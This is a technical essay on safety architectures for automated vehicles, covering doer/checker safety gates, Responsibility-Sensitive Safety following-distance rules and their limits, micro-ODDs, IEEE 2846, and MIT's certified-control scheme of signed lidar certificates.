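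The backup planner has its own safety gate, with a buffer that holds the latest stopping plan to pass the gate's tests. If a new plan fails, the gate discards it and keeps the stored one. The gate re-checks the stored plan against the current map in every cycle, because a plan that was safe a second ago may now lead to a collision. It also uses a timer to limit how long the backup planner has to stop the car after taking control, and cuts the planner off when time runs out. Without the timer, a faulty backup planner could keep driving indefinitely on plans that avoid collisions but never bring the car to a stop.

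The permissive envelope prevents the primary planner from putting the car in a state where it can no longer carry out its stopping plan. Suppose the stopping plan is to brake gently into a lay-by 60 metres ahead, and the primary planner proposes accelerating down an empty lane. The new path is clear, but within a second or two the car would be going too fast to stop in the lay-by. The envelope therefore limits how sharply the primary channel may accelerate, brake or change its steering. At the level of speed and steering commands, the backup gate calculates these limits by adding fixed margins to the values in the current stopping plan. If engineers choose the wrong margins, the gate fails even when its code is correct, just as a torque monitor fails when its pedal table is wrong.

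The priority selector comes last and forwards the primary command if one arrives. If only a backup command arrives, it forwards that. If neither arrives, it triggers a motion-stop command, a low-level action such as applying the brakes and cutting the throttle. For an aircraft, the patent suggests deploying a parachute.

The example system uses the pattern in two stages, first to plan the path and then to turn it into speed and steering commands. It therefore has four doers and four gates in front of a single selector.

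### A tree falls across the road

The patent illustrates the backup planner with a car that is about to pass to the left of a tree when the tree falls across its path. The example involves no software fault, but we can add one by supposing that the primary planner also freezes and keeps sending its old path.

1. Perception marks the map cells under the fallen trunk as occupied.
2. The primary gate lays the old path over the new map, finds that it crosses occupied cells, and sends nothing on.
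3. The change to the map triggers the backup planner, which generates three stopping paths, t0, t1 and t2. Path t0 stops clear of the trunk, so the planner selects it.
4. The backup gate tests t0 against the same map, stores it and passes it on.
5. In the second stage, the primary channel has no path to follow and goes silent. The backup channel turns t0 into speed and steering commands, and its gate checks those as well.
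6. The priority selector receives only the backup commands and forwards them to the brakes, steering and throttle. The car stops.

If the car is too large to stop in the time calculated for t0, the trunk also blocks t2, and the planner takes t1. The car has already begun to turn left, so it may be able to turn more sharply left but not back to the right.

If the backup planner has also frozen, the gate falls back on the stored plan. That plan was made before the tree fell, so it may run into the trunk. If it does, the re-check rejects it, neither channel produces an output, and the selector triggers a motion stop.

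The motion stop is the blind stop that the design was meant to avoid, and the architecture only makes it rarer. Suppose the primary gate rejects a path once in 100 hours of driving and the backup channel has no valid plan on one in a thousand of those occasions. A motion stop then happens once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one every ten days. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable planners would cause availability problems, meaning that the car stops or enters its backup mode too often. If a sudden stop in a tunnel is dangerous, that is also a safety problem, and with both planners rated only QM, the designer has no evidence of how often it will happen.

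### Why stopping plans end at standstill

Koopman and colleagues require every backup plan to end with the car stationary, which rules out a plan that swerves around the tree and drives on. A car that is still moving at the end of its plan may be heading for something its sensors couldn't detect when the plan began. Their example is a boulder just out of sensor range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) can detect obstacles up to 100 metres away. It swerves past a tree without slowing, which takes three seconds and 75 metres. A boulder that was out of range at 110 metres when the swerve began is now 35 metres away. The car needs 52 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so it will hit the boulder if there is no room to steer around it. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because no later action can prevent the crash.

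A plan that ends at standstill within the known area avoids this. It also limits how far ahead the backup planner has to search, which keeps the computation manageable. Once stopped, the car is safe from stationary obstacles for as long as it takes someone to deal with the fault, but if it stops in a lane, another vehicle could still hit it from behind.

### Planning is a search, checking is a single pass

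The argument for simple gates is that checking a path takes less computation than finding one. A planner has to search an enormous number of possible paths for a good one. A gate simulates the car driving along a single path on a grid of free and blocked cells, and rejects the path if the car touches a blocked cell.

A planner that chooses between a left arc, a right arc and a straight line at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. A practical planner examines only a small sample of them, often chosen at random, which makes the planner hard to verify. The gate checks only one path. If that path is 75 metres long and the gate tests a position every half metre, it tests 150 positions. A car measuring 5 by 2 metres covers 160 cells of a 25-centimetre grid, so the whole check takes 24,000 look-ups. The procedure is the same every time, and engineers can calculate the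 longest it will take.

The gate still has to convert the commanded speeds and steering into positions using equations of motion, and it tests those positions only at a certain resolution. The patent defines a safe trajectory as one that does not intersect an obstacle on the map, so the gate can approve a path that runs a red light. It can also approve a path through an empty cell that a cyclist will enter two seconds from now. It will reject that path once the cyclist is in the cell, but by then the car may be too close to stop. To reject it earlier, the gate would need a prediction of what the cyclist will do, and predicting people is much harder than looking up cells.

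Koopman and colleagues also assume that the world model contains enough information to represent all obstacles. The design's safety depends mostly on this assumption. In the example system, both planners and both of their gates use the same grid from the same perception stage, so having two channels gives no protection when perception misses an obstacle. If it misses a pedestrian, for example, the primary planner may plan a path through the pedestrian's position, the backup planner may plan a stop there, and both gates will approve.

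Even filling in the cells is difficult. One simple method decides whether a cell is blocked by how high the object in it rises above flat ground. This works better on ordinary roads than on rough terrain, but Koopman and colleagues note that sensor calibration errors can cause mistakes even on a good road. They mention applying dependability measures to perception too, but give no design. Their planners pass the malicious-doer test for collisions with mapped obstacles, but a malicious perception system would defeat every gate.

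### What still needs high integrity

The patent concludes that only the checkers need high integrity and that no single component has to be fail-operational. But its description places stricter requirements on the priority selector than on the gates, because the selector has to keep working when a primary or backup command fails to arrive. The selector may stop sending output only if this triggers a motion stop, so a downstream component has to detect the missing output and apply the brakes.

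The table follows the patent for the planners, gates and selector. The last three rows follow from how the design works.

| Part | High integrity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup planners, and the software that turns paths into commands | No | A gate checks their output |
| The four gates, including the buffer and the envelope | Yes | Nothing checks a gate |
| Priority selector | Yes | Every command passes through it |
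| Motion stop, brakes and steering | Yes | They carry out the safe action |
| Perception | Yes, for obstacles | All the collision checks depend on its map |
| Timing and communication | Yes | The design detects silent parts by timeouts |

The first row contains the software that is hardest to verify, so the design does save verification effort. But perception, where the neural networks usually are, is in the high-integrity part of the table.

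Koopman and colleagues describe the system's behavior in nine conditions, one with no faults and eight in which a single planner, command generator or gate fails. The car doesn't hit an obstacle in any of them, but some lead to motion stops that a better design would avoid. For example, if the primary software that turns paths into commands fails, the backup planner isn't notified that it is now in charge. It keeps submitting fresh plans until the time limit expires and the selector orders a motion stop. Notifying the backup planner would allow a controlled stop. Losing the backup gate in the second stage is worse, because it stops the output of both channels. The primary gate needs the envelope that the backup gate supplies, so even a working primary planner can't continue.

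In every gate failure among the nine listed conditions, the gate crashes and goes silent. None of the conditions covers a gate that approves a bad path, and the architecture's only defence against that is how rigorously engineers build the gate.

### Evidence from real vehicle data

The example system used a simulated vehicle, lidar and perception, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work with a real map. Koopman and colleagues observe that monitors of this kind had so far succeeded mainly on remote-controlled vehicles, where a person still does the planning.

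Carnegie Mellon did test monitors on recorded data from real systems. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), a doctoral thesis from the university, deals with vehicles built from purchased components whose code the engineers cannot inspect or change. Its monitor reads the messages on the vehicle's internal network and checks them against written rules. A rule might require that cruise control switch off within half a second of the driver pressing the brake. The thesis includes proofs that the monitoring algorithms are correct, checks of logs from several system tests, and a real-time replay of recorded network traffic to show that the monitor could keep up.

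A related case study from the same year applied such a monitor to test logs from an autonomous research vehicle and found violations of several safety requirements. The monitor can therefore catch real faults without access to the doer's code, but the result doesn't show how many violations it missed. A monitor that only reads network traffic cannot block anything, so the case study tested whether a checker can detect faults, not whether it can supply a safe action.

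### Giving the checker its own view of the road

In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević deal with the shared map by giving the checker its own perception. Their design is of a type often called doer/checker/fallback, in which a fallback system takes over if the checker blocks the doer's trajectory.

Mehmed and colleagues divide the doer/checker pair into three regions and assume that a fault in one cannot spread to the others. The first contains the doer. The second contains the checker's sensor processing, which calculates the free space around the car and should be simpler and safer than the doer's. The third contains only the final comparison, which accepts a trajectory if it lies entirely inside that free space. They suggest building this small third region as a fail-silent ASIL D component.

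The doer's and checker's separate views of the road will sometimes differ even when nothing is broken. If the checker's simpler software draws a larger box around a parked car than the doer's software does, a safe path may cross the edge of that box and trigger a false alarm. If the checker responds by braking hard in normal traffic, the car behind may run into the automated vehicle.

To remedy this, they have the checker send its free space to the doer before the doer plans. The doer then plans only inside the area that both classify as free. Its trajectory should pass the check, but the system is less permissive, since the car may have to take a less comfortable route around obstacles that the checker has drawn too large.

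The checker remains independent despite this exchange because information flows only from checker to doer. A faulty doer therefore can't influence the map that the checker uses to judge it. A faulty message from the checker also can't cause a healthy doer to drive somewhere the doer considers blocked, because taking the overlap of the two areas can remove free space but never add any.

Mehmed and colleagues modelled the design in a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a system can reach. They used k-induction, which first proves that the property holds in every state reachable in the first k − 1 steps, then proves that whenever it has held for k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. Together, these proofs show that the property always holds. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and the verification ran in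 seconds on a laptop.

The proof compares the real system with an ideal one that never fails. In the first version, Mehmed and colleagues had to assume that a working checker accepts every trajectory from a working doer. Adding the exchange of free space to the design removed the need for this assumption. They could then prove that if the doer works correctly, the output either matches the ideal or differs from it only because the checker's perception is faulty. When it is faulty, the checker may block the trajectory, or the doer may find another one that passes.

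The proof therefore rules out false alarms caused by ordinary differences in precision, but not those caused by a broken checker. It also relies on the model's assumption that the doer can always find a path through the overlap while both sides are working. On a narrow street, a checker that draws generous boxes could leave no gap, and the car would have to stop even though neither side had failed.

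The proof does not cover misses. Mehmed and colleagues leave them to diverse design, decomposition and certification, and assume that only one region fails at a time. That assumption fits poorly with a doer rated QM. If the checker's perception has a permanent blind spot, say for dark trailers at night, the doer will sooner or later make a mistake that the checker misses because of it.

The model also stops when the fallback takes over. If only one region can fail, the fallback is healthy whenever the car needs it. But a fallback that spends months on standby could have an undetected fault. As with Simplex, either something has to check the fallback or engineers have to build it to high integrity.

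Törngren and colleagues accept that burden. Their backup channel has a simplified world model and its own additional, highly reliable sensors, which they envision as developed from those in today's active-safety systems. It runs all the time so that it can take over immediately, and it can optionally send a regular "live signal" so that the main channel can detect a failure of the backup. They expect the whole backup channel to be highly critical. They suggest that simpler perception might make up for some of the main channel's weaknesses but could also create new hazards through false alarms.

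In Törngren and colleagues' design, the backup takes over when the main channel reports an error or behaves implausibly, or when the driving situation breaks a safety constraint that the main channel should have respected, such as not following the car ahead too closely or not moving into a lane where another vehicle is approaching. Because no designer can list every dangerous situation in advance, they add a general estimate of risk, calculated while the car is driving. They had not yet built or tested the design, but after long discussions about which channel should do what, they found that a main difficulty was writing safety constraints that cover all the relevant hazards.

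## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: writing down what counts as unsafe

Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance systems, has made the best-known attempt to write such constraints down. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that define when a car is dangerously close to another road user and what it must then do. RSS addresses bad driving decisions made when nothing in the car is broken, a problem ISO 26262 leaves out. The rules don't depend on how the planning software works, so a checker can apply them to any doer.

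RSS allows for what other road users may do next, whereas Carnegie Mellon's gates check a path only against the present positions of obstacles. It mostly avoids prediction by assuming limits on what others may reasonably do, such as how hard the car in front will brake. A situation is safe if the automated car could still avoid a collision when the others reach those limits.

Some such limits are unavoidable. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot avoid a crash if the cars around it steer into it, so a rule that demanded absolute safety would rule out driving altogether. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their standard on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They also wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows, because road testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

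### Five rules and an induction

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with a single lane in which nobody reverses. The following distance is safe if the rear car could stop without hitting the front car in the worst case that the limits allow. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as the limits permit, while the rear car speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only at its guaranteed rate.

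If the distance is shorter than the safe distance, the situation is dangerous and the follower must make a "proper response". After its response time, it must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the distance is safe again. If it is already stationary, it must not start moving.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction over time.

1. The follower sets off only when the distance is safe.
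2. While the distance stays safe, the cars can't collide, because they would have to pass through a dangerous distance first.
3. When the distance becomes dangerous, it has only just fallen below the safe value. By definition, that leaves enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision.
4. The response ends with the distance safe again or with the follower stopped, waiting until it is safe to set off. Either way, the next stretch of driving starts from a safe distance and the argument repeats from step 2.

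The argument assumes all of the following:

- The car in front never brakes harder than the assumed maximum and never moves backwards.
- The follower reacts within its response time, accelerates no harder than assumed, and can always brake at its guaranteed rate.
- The follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest braking assumed for the car in front.
- The follower knows the distance and both speeds.
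- The gap closes continuously, so no car cuts into it and no boulder falls into it.

With several lanes, the result is weaker. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If every car responds properly, no cars collide. A car that follows the rules may still crash if another driver doesn't, but the other driver is then responsible under RSS.

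### Working out the following distance

Let the follower travel at speed v and the car in front at speed u. The follower accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B.

1. While responding, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b.
3. The car in front covers u² ÷ 2B before it stops.
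4. The initial gap has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the follower has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at 3 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56.3 metres. The follower covers 15.4 metres before it brakes, reaching 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop, so the minimum distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 82.7 metres, and the minimum distance is about 42 metres.

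The checker needs accurate values for its own car's braking ability and the road's grip. Suppose it uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² and approves a gap of 42 metres, but on a wet road the car can only brake at 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the following car will hit it at about 65 km/h, even though the checker applied its formula correctly.

It would be safer to assume weak brakes, but the required gap would then be 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers commonly keep less than 1.5 seconds. Other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. The assumption about the car in front involves the same trade-off. If the checker allowed for that car stopping instantly, the required gap would increase from 42 metres to 98.

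### Brakes, slopes and ice

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what it would take to supply the formula with correct numbers. Intel, which was testing RSS in a fleet with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast. The paper confirms the formula for common situations but finds that it misses some collisions. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so a following car with better brakes can pass the test even though it would hit the car in front while both are still moving.

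For example, suppose both vehicles are again travelling at 30 m/s, but the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the vehicle in front, perhaps a heavily loaded lorry, brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the follower stops sooner. But the follower is faster than the vehicle in front for the first 1.4 seconds and closes the gap by 2.4 metres, so it needs at least that much room. The induction excludes this case by assuming that the follower has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula to cover it.

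Correcting the formula for slopes and bends is easier than measuring the quantities it needs. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the safe distance from 42 metres to about 50. On a bend, the tyres have to supply the turning force as well as the braking force. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and are using 5 to turn, about 6.2 is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles.

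Grip also varies over short distances. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that brakes hard on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. An average friction value for the road would be wrong for both. A local weather service could help, but it would become safety-critical as soon as the checker relied on it. The checker would also have to allow for worn, wet or overheated brakes on its own car, and for better tyres or brakes that the owner may have fitted to the car in front.

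They calculated minimum distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under many combinations of braking ability, and the results ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. The longest distance is for a follower on ice behind a car that can brake at more than 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. Nobody would accept a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road, so using one worst-case setting for all conditions is unworkable.

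Their solution is to divide the operational design domain into many small "micro-ODDs", such as a dry, flat motorway or an icy hill, and to prove a safe distance for each. Each proof covers the worst values that the micro-ODD's boundaries allow. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD. The car can select cautiously, for example by switching to an icy-road setting before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather.

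This makes the checker more permissive, but it also makes the selector safety-critical. If the selector chooses "dry road" on black ice, even a proven rule no longer guarantees safety, so the selector needs the same integrity as the rest of the checker.

Some events violate the assumptions of any micro-ODD engineers are likely to define. The car in front may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it, or it may slide backwards down an icy hill.

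A checker can detect some wrong assumptions while the car is driving. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes monitors, derived from a safety proof, that compare the vehicle's observed motion with the equations in the proof. Such a monitor would detect a car slowing at 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² assumed in the proof, but only once the car was braking, which may be too late. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time, but note that this needs more work.

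### IEEE 2846 and the meaning of "reasonable"

RSS has parameters for how other road users behave but doesn't set their values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set them, because they determine what every driver may assume about every other. Standard 2846 from IEEE, the engineers' association, addresses part of the problem (IEEE, 2022). For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers of safety models must consider. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, and a Waymo employee was acting chair by June 2022. A 2025 amendment adds scenarios and road users.

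The developer still largely chooses the values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, recommends ways to identify and validate them. IEEE's working group states in its published scope that the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer who follows IEEE 2846 can show that the checker's rules rest on assumptions other engineers consider necessary. This is useful evidence for a safety case, but it doesn't show that the list of unsafe situations is complete.

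### From one formula to 26 definitions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need one definition for the single-lane formula, and 26 in total once they have covered junctions, car parks, pedestrians and hidden road users.

| Situation | What the rules add | What the checker also has to know | Definitions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, same direction | Safe following distance | Gap, speeds, braking limits | 1 |
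| One lane, oncoming cars | Head-on distance, proper response | Who is on the wrong side | 4 |
| Several lanes | Safe sideways distance | Lane shapes, sideways speeds | 10 |
| Another driver responds badly | Evasive manoeuvres | The other car's likely path, free space nearby | 13 |
| Junctions and merges | Right of way | Possible routes, priorities, traffic lights | 18 |
| Car parks | Safety of two-dimensional paths | Headings and turning rates | 22 |
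| Pedestrians | New limits on speed and direction | Where each pedestrian may go, who has priority | 22 |
| Hidden road users | Limits on what may emerge | Which areas are out of sight | 26 |

RSS needs separate rules for junctions because its lane-based rules would make a car on the main road slow down for side-road traffic that is about to give way. Those rules treat a car approaching on the side road as one moving sideways very fast. At junctions, RSS instead gives one route priority, and a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. A traffic light changes which route has priority, but a green light does not excuse driving into a car that is stuck in the junction when there is room to stop.

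How much room a car must leave around a pedestrian depends heavily on the limits assumed for the pedestrian's movement. If a person standing in a residential street is assumed to take half a second to respond and to accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², the car must stay at least 50 centimetres away. If the person is standing on the pavement at a red light, they can be assumed to stay there, and the car can drive past at normal speed.

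Hidden road users are the hardest case, because a car that had to allow for a child stepping out from behind every parked vehicle could hardly move. RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't step out in front of it and that hidden vehicles stay within certain speeds. These assumptions can vary by location, so a developer could make them more cautious near a school.

The malicious-doer test shows the danger of this assumption. A malicious doer behind an RSS checker could not deliberately run into the car in front if the checker's inputs were right. But it could drive past a row of parked cars at the highest speed the limits allow and hit a child who ran out. The checker would allow this because the rules classify the child's behaviour as unreasonable. A careful human driver would slow down on seeing a ball roll into the road. Koopman and colleagues suggest using such clues to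 switch the car to a micro-ODD with a very low speed, which requires the checker to recognise clues such as the ball.

Under RSS, sometimes nobody is responsible for a crash. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. If the follower can't swerve too, it hits that vehicle. RSS allowed the follower to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. That driver broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that such a crash can't happen if everyone follows all 26 definitions, but that is little help to one automated car among human drivers.

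The computation stays manageable because the checker considers each road user separately, works out how that one limits the car's acceleration or steering, and obeys the strictest limits. With 30 road users nearby, it does 30 separate calculations instead of one joint calculation over all their possible movements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to keep these calculations separate. For instance, a car does not have to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that requirement could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

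### RSS as the checker and the safe action

An RSS rule supplies two of the things a checker needs, a test (the rule's condition) and a safe action (its proper response). *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) puts such rules into the Simplex architecture. The condition determines when control switches from the doer to the simple controller, which carries out the proper response. The doer regains control once the condition holds with a margin. The paper also develops a logic for proving such designs safe without knowing how the doer works.

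A formal proof is feasible for a single rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. It also shows how to turn the proven model into Python simulation code to which the safety proof still applies. However, the proof covers only movement along the lane. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the general difficulty that engineers have to derive and prove a separate rule for each driving scenario.

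Pulling over to the roadside, the safe action in Carnegie Mellon's design, shows how much work a goal adds. The original RSS rules prevent collisions but don't get the car anywhere. A car that only keeps its distance from the one ahead may never find a gap to merge into and can remain trapped in its lane. Researchers therefore extended RSS to "goal-aware" rules, which also guarantee that the car reaches its target. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B*, modelled such a manoeuvre with three other cars:

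1. Adjust speed to match a gap between two cars in the next lane.
2. Move into that lane.
3. Move onto the shoulder.
4. Brake to a stop at the chosen place.

Each stage has its own condition and proper response. Engineers derive the conditions by working backwards from the last stage, so that each stage ends in a state from which the next can begin. In the last stage, the distance to the stopping place must be at least v² ÷ 2b. While trying to prove this stage safe, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the decision logic must switch away from the doer if two more control cycles at full acceleration could break the condition. Switching only after the condition fails would be too late, because the switch takes time.

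The pull-over rules assume that the three other cars keep a constant speed, which real drivers often won't. Eberhart and colleagues therefore add a second layer. If another car changes speed, the system falls back on the original collision-avoidance rule and no longer guarantees that the automated car will reach the shoulder.

The arithmetic in RSS is still simple, and a checker that enforces only the following distance could be small enough to build to ASIL D. The full set of rules is probably still simpler than a planner that has to choose among millions of paths. But it needs lane shapes, priorities, traffic-light states, people's possible movements and a map of what the car can't see. Most of that comes from perception, the hardest part of the car to verify, and the rules have become more complete mainly by relying on it more. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI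 Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that RSS relies on the same model of the surroundings as the doer, a weakness it shares with Carnegie Mellon's gates.

### What would a complete definition look like?

One way to judge whether the rules are complete is to compare them with the ways cars crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a NHTSA study that used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers. A checker that only prevents the car from hitting whatever is ahead misses many of these categories. RSS covers more of them, and Mobileye has applied it to NHTSA's crash types in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*.

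Covering all 37 categories would still not make the definition complete, because a list of past crashes can reveal gaps in the rules but can't show that none remain. A doer rated QM may also fail in ways that no human driver has. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human crashes may be a poor guide to how an automated system fails. For example, a neural network can misread a road sign because of a small sticker that a human driver would ignore.

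Bloomfield and Rushby also give an argument against needing such a list. Many circumstances can lead to a crash, but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, essentially braking or steering away. A checker that acts at that point needs to detect that a collision is close and choose the right response. It doesn't need to identify the cause, such as a misread sign, a misjudged gap or a software crash in the doer. Engineers would then have to show that the checker always chooses correctly, which could be much easier than listing every cause.

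This works best for an obstacle that is straight ahead and visible in time. In American Automobile Association tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, existing automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at junctions. A car about to be hit from the side may need to brake, speed up or stay where it is, and the checker has to determine which.

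A checker that intervenes only at the last second also can't make up for the doer having chosen too high a speed earlier. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h it stops after 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h it covers almost 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 43 km/h. Only a lower speed before the child was visible could have prevented the collision, so the checker would have needed a rule limiting speed near parked vans.

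A checker that acts late must also act abruptly, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple checkers, each designed for one micro-ODD. In dense traffic, a checker could use forward radar to trigger emergency braking, while on a motorway another could use a camera to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. Each checker would stay small, but selecting the right one would require a separate detector, which would also need high integrity.

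The last-second argument is a good reason to add an emergency checker to almost any automated car. It does not justify rating the doer QM, because the doer still decides how fast to approach places it can't see into, and by the last second some crashes are unavoidable. RSS can limit speed earlier, but only for the dangers its designers chose to treat as reasonable. The tiny miss rate calculated earlier for a QM doer has to include crashes caused by the dangers they left out.

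Some harms involve no collision. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A car that enters a closed construction zone, as several of Waymo's did in 2026, may also keep every distance that RSS requires.

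## Certified control: keeping the checker small by making the doer supply evidence

RSS and Carnegie Mellon's gates rely on the car's perception software, so engineers have to either verify that software too or give the checker simpler sensing of its own. In *Certified Control* (2021), Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, mostly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, first considered simpler sensing and concluded that it wouldn't work. They instead proposed that the doer supply evidence that each action is safe, so that the checker only has to examine the evidence.

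### Three properties that conflict

Jackson and colleagues want a checker to have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the doer's action would be a safety risk.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents collisions in a wide range of typical conditions, and doesn't merely make them less severe.

It is easy to build a tolerant checker that raises few false alarms, or a sensitive one that misses few dangers. To do both, a checker has to tell real dangers from harmless objects, which seems to require perception too complex to verify.

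Snow is the main example in the work on certified control. Suppose a checker uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and brakes when more than 10% of the reflections come from within the car's stopping distance. It will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but the car would also brake for snowflakes. Software that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but engineers would then have to verify the filter.

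By this standard, automatic emergency braking is not sensitive enough, because it may act too late, and RSS is not verifiable, because it needs the car's full perception. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same choice between crude checkers that engineers can assure and more capable ones they can't.

None of this proves that the three properties are incompatible. A sensor that could see through snow, for example, would allow a simpler checker.

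### Evidence in place of perception

In certified control, the doer sends the checker a certificate with up to three parts: the action it proposes, a selection of sensor readings, and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. The checker tests the certificate against fixed rules. When engineers design the car, they write these rules and the argument that an action is safe if its certificate passes them.

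Carnegie Mellon's gates rely on the principle that checking a path is easier than finding one. Certified control extends this principle to perception. The doer can use any algorithm, including a neural network, to find readings that support its case, and the check doesn't depend on how it found them.

Because the readings pass through the doer, the checker needs a way to detect tampering. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) compares several digital signature schemes. In the simplest, the sensor and the checker share a secret number that the doer doesn't have. For each reading, the sensor combines the measurement, the time and the secret into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and the checker repeats the calculation. If the doer alters a reading, the hashes don't match. The timestamp prevents the doer from reusing genuine readings from before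 an obstacle appeared.

Signing and verifying 100 lidar points this way took 1.4 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with about 500 milliseconds for RSA, a widely used public-key method. The scanner produces a new scan every 50 milliseconds, so of the two, only the simple scheme is fast enough.

In MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop if the checker rejects a certificate. Engineers still have to build that controller, the sensors, the brakes and the steering to high integrity, so certified control doesn't make the safe stop any easier to provide.

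### A lidar certificate, step by step

Jackson and colleagues' most developed example is a certificate for driving straight ahead. A lidar point shows that the laser beam met nothing between the scanner and that point. If enough beams cross the lane ahead without meeting anything nearby, there is no room for a large obstacle.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car needs 40 metres to stop and the lane is 3.6 metres wide.

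1. The doer removes the points it takes for snow, which have few neighbours, and selects rows of points that cover the lane.
2. The checker verifies each point's signature and timestamp.
3. It checks that every point is at least 40 metres away.
4. It projects the points onto an imaginary upright screen 40 metres ahead. A point 80 metres away and 1 metre to the right, for example, lands half a metre to the right on the screen.
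5. It checks that each row spans the full width of the lane and that the rows extend from the top of the required area to the bottom.
6. It checks that neighbouring points in a row are no more than 40 centimetres apart on the screen, and that the vertical gaps between rows are also within a limit.

Now suppose a box 60 centimetres wide stands 25 metres ahead. It blocks a strip of the screen 0.6 × 40 ÷ 25 = 0.96 metres wide. Richmond goes through the ways a faulty or malicious doer might try to hide such an obstacle:

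- If the certificate includes any point on the box, that point is only 25 metres away and fails the distance check.
- If the doer leaves out all the points on the box, the row has a gap of at least 96 centimetres and fails the spacing check.
- If the doer leaves out that whole side of the lane, the row doesn't span the lane.
- If the doer invents a point behind the box, it has no valid signature.

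A snowflake is different because it blocks so little of the screen. A flake 1 centimetre across and 5 metres away blocks only 8 centimetres, so the doer can leave it out and still pass. The checker therefore doesn't need to identify snow. If the doer's filter removes too much, the gaps become too wide to pass.

This works only if the checker gets its limits from a trusted source. In Richmond's version, the checker stored the lane size and the required distance. Jackson and colleagues list these values, and the maximum gaps, among the contents of the certificate. A malicious doer that could choose these values freely would supply a stopping distance that is too short, such as 5 metres.

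### Race-car tests and a 32-line checker

The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car with a real lidar scanner. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The doer filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. The team then set the filter to remove too much, so that it also deleted some plastic cables representing fallen branches. The checker found the gaps and rejected the certificate.

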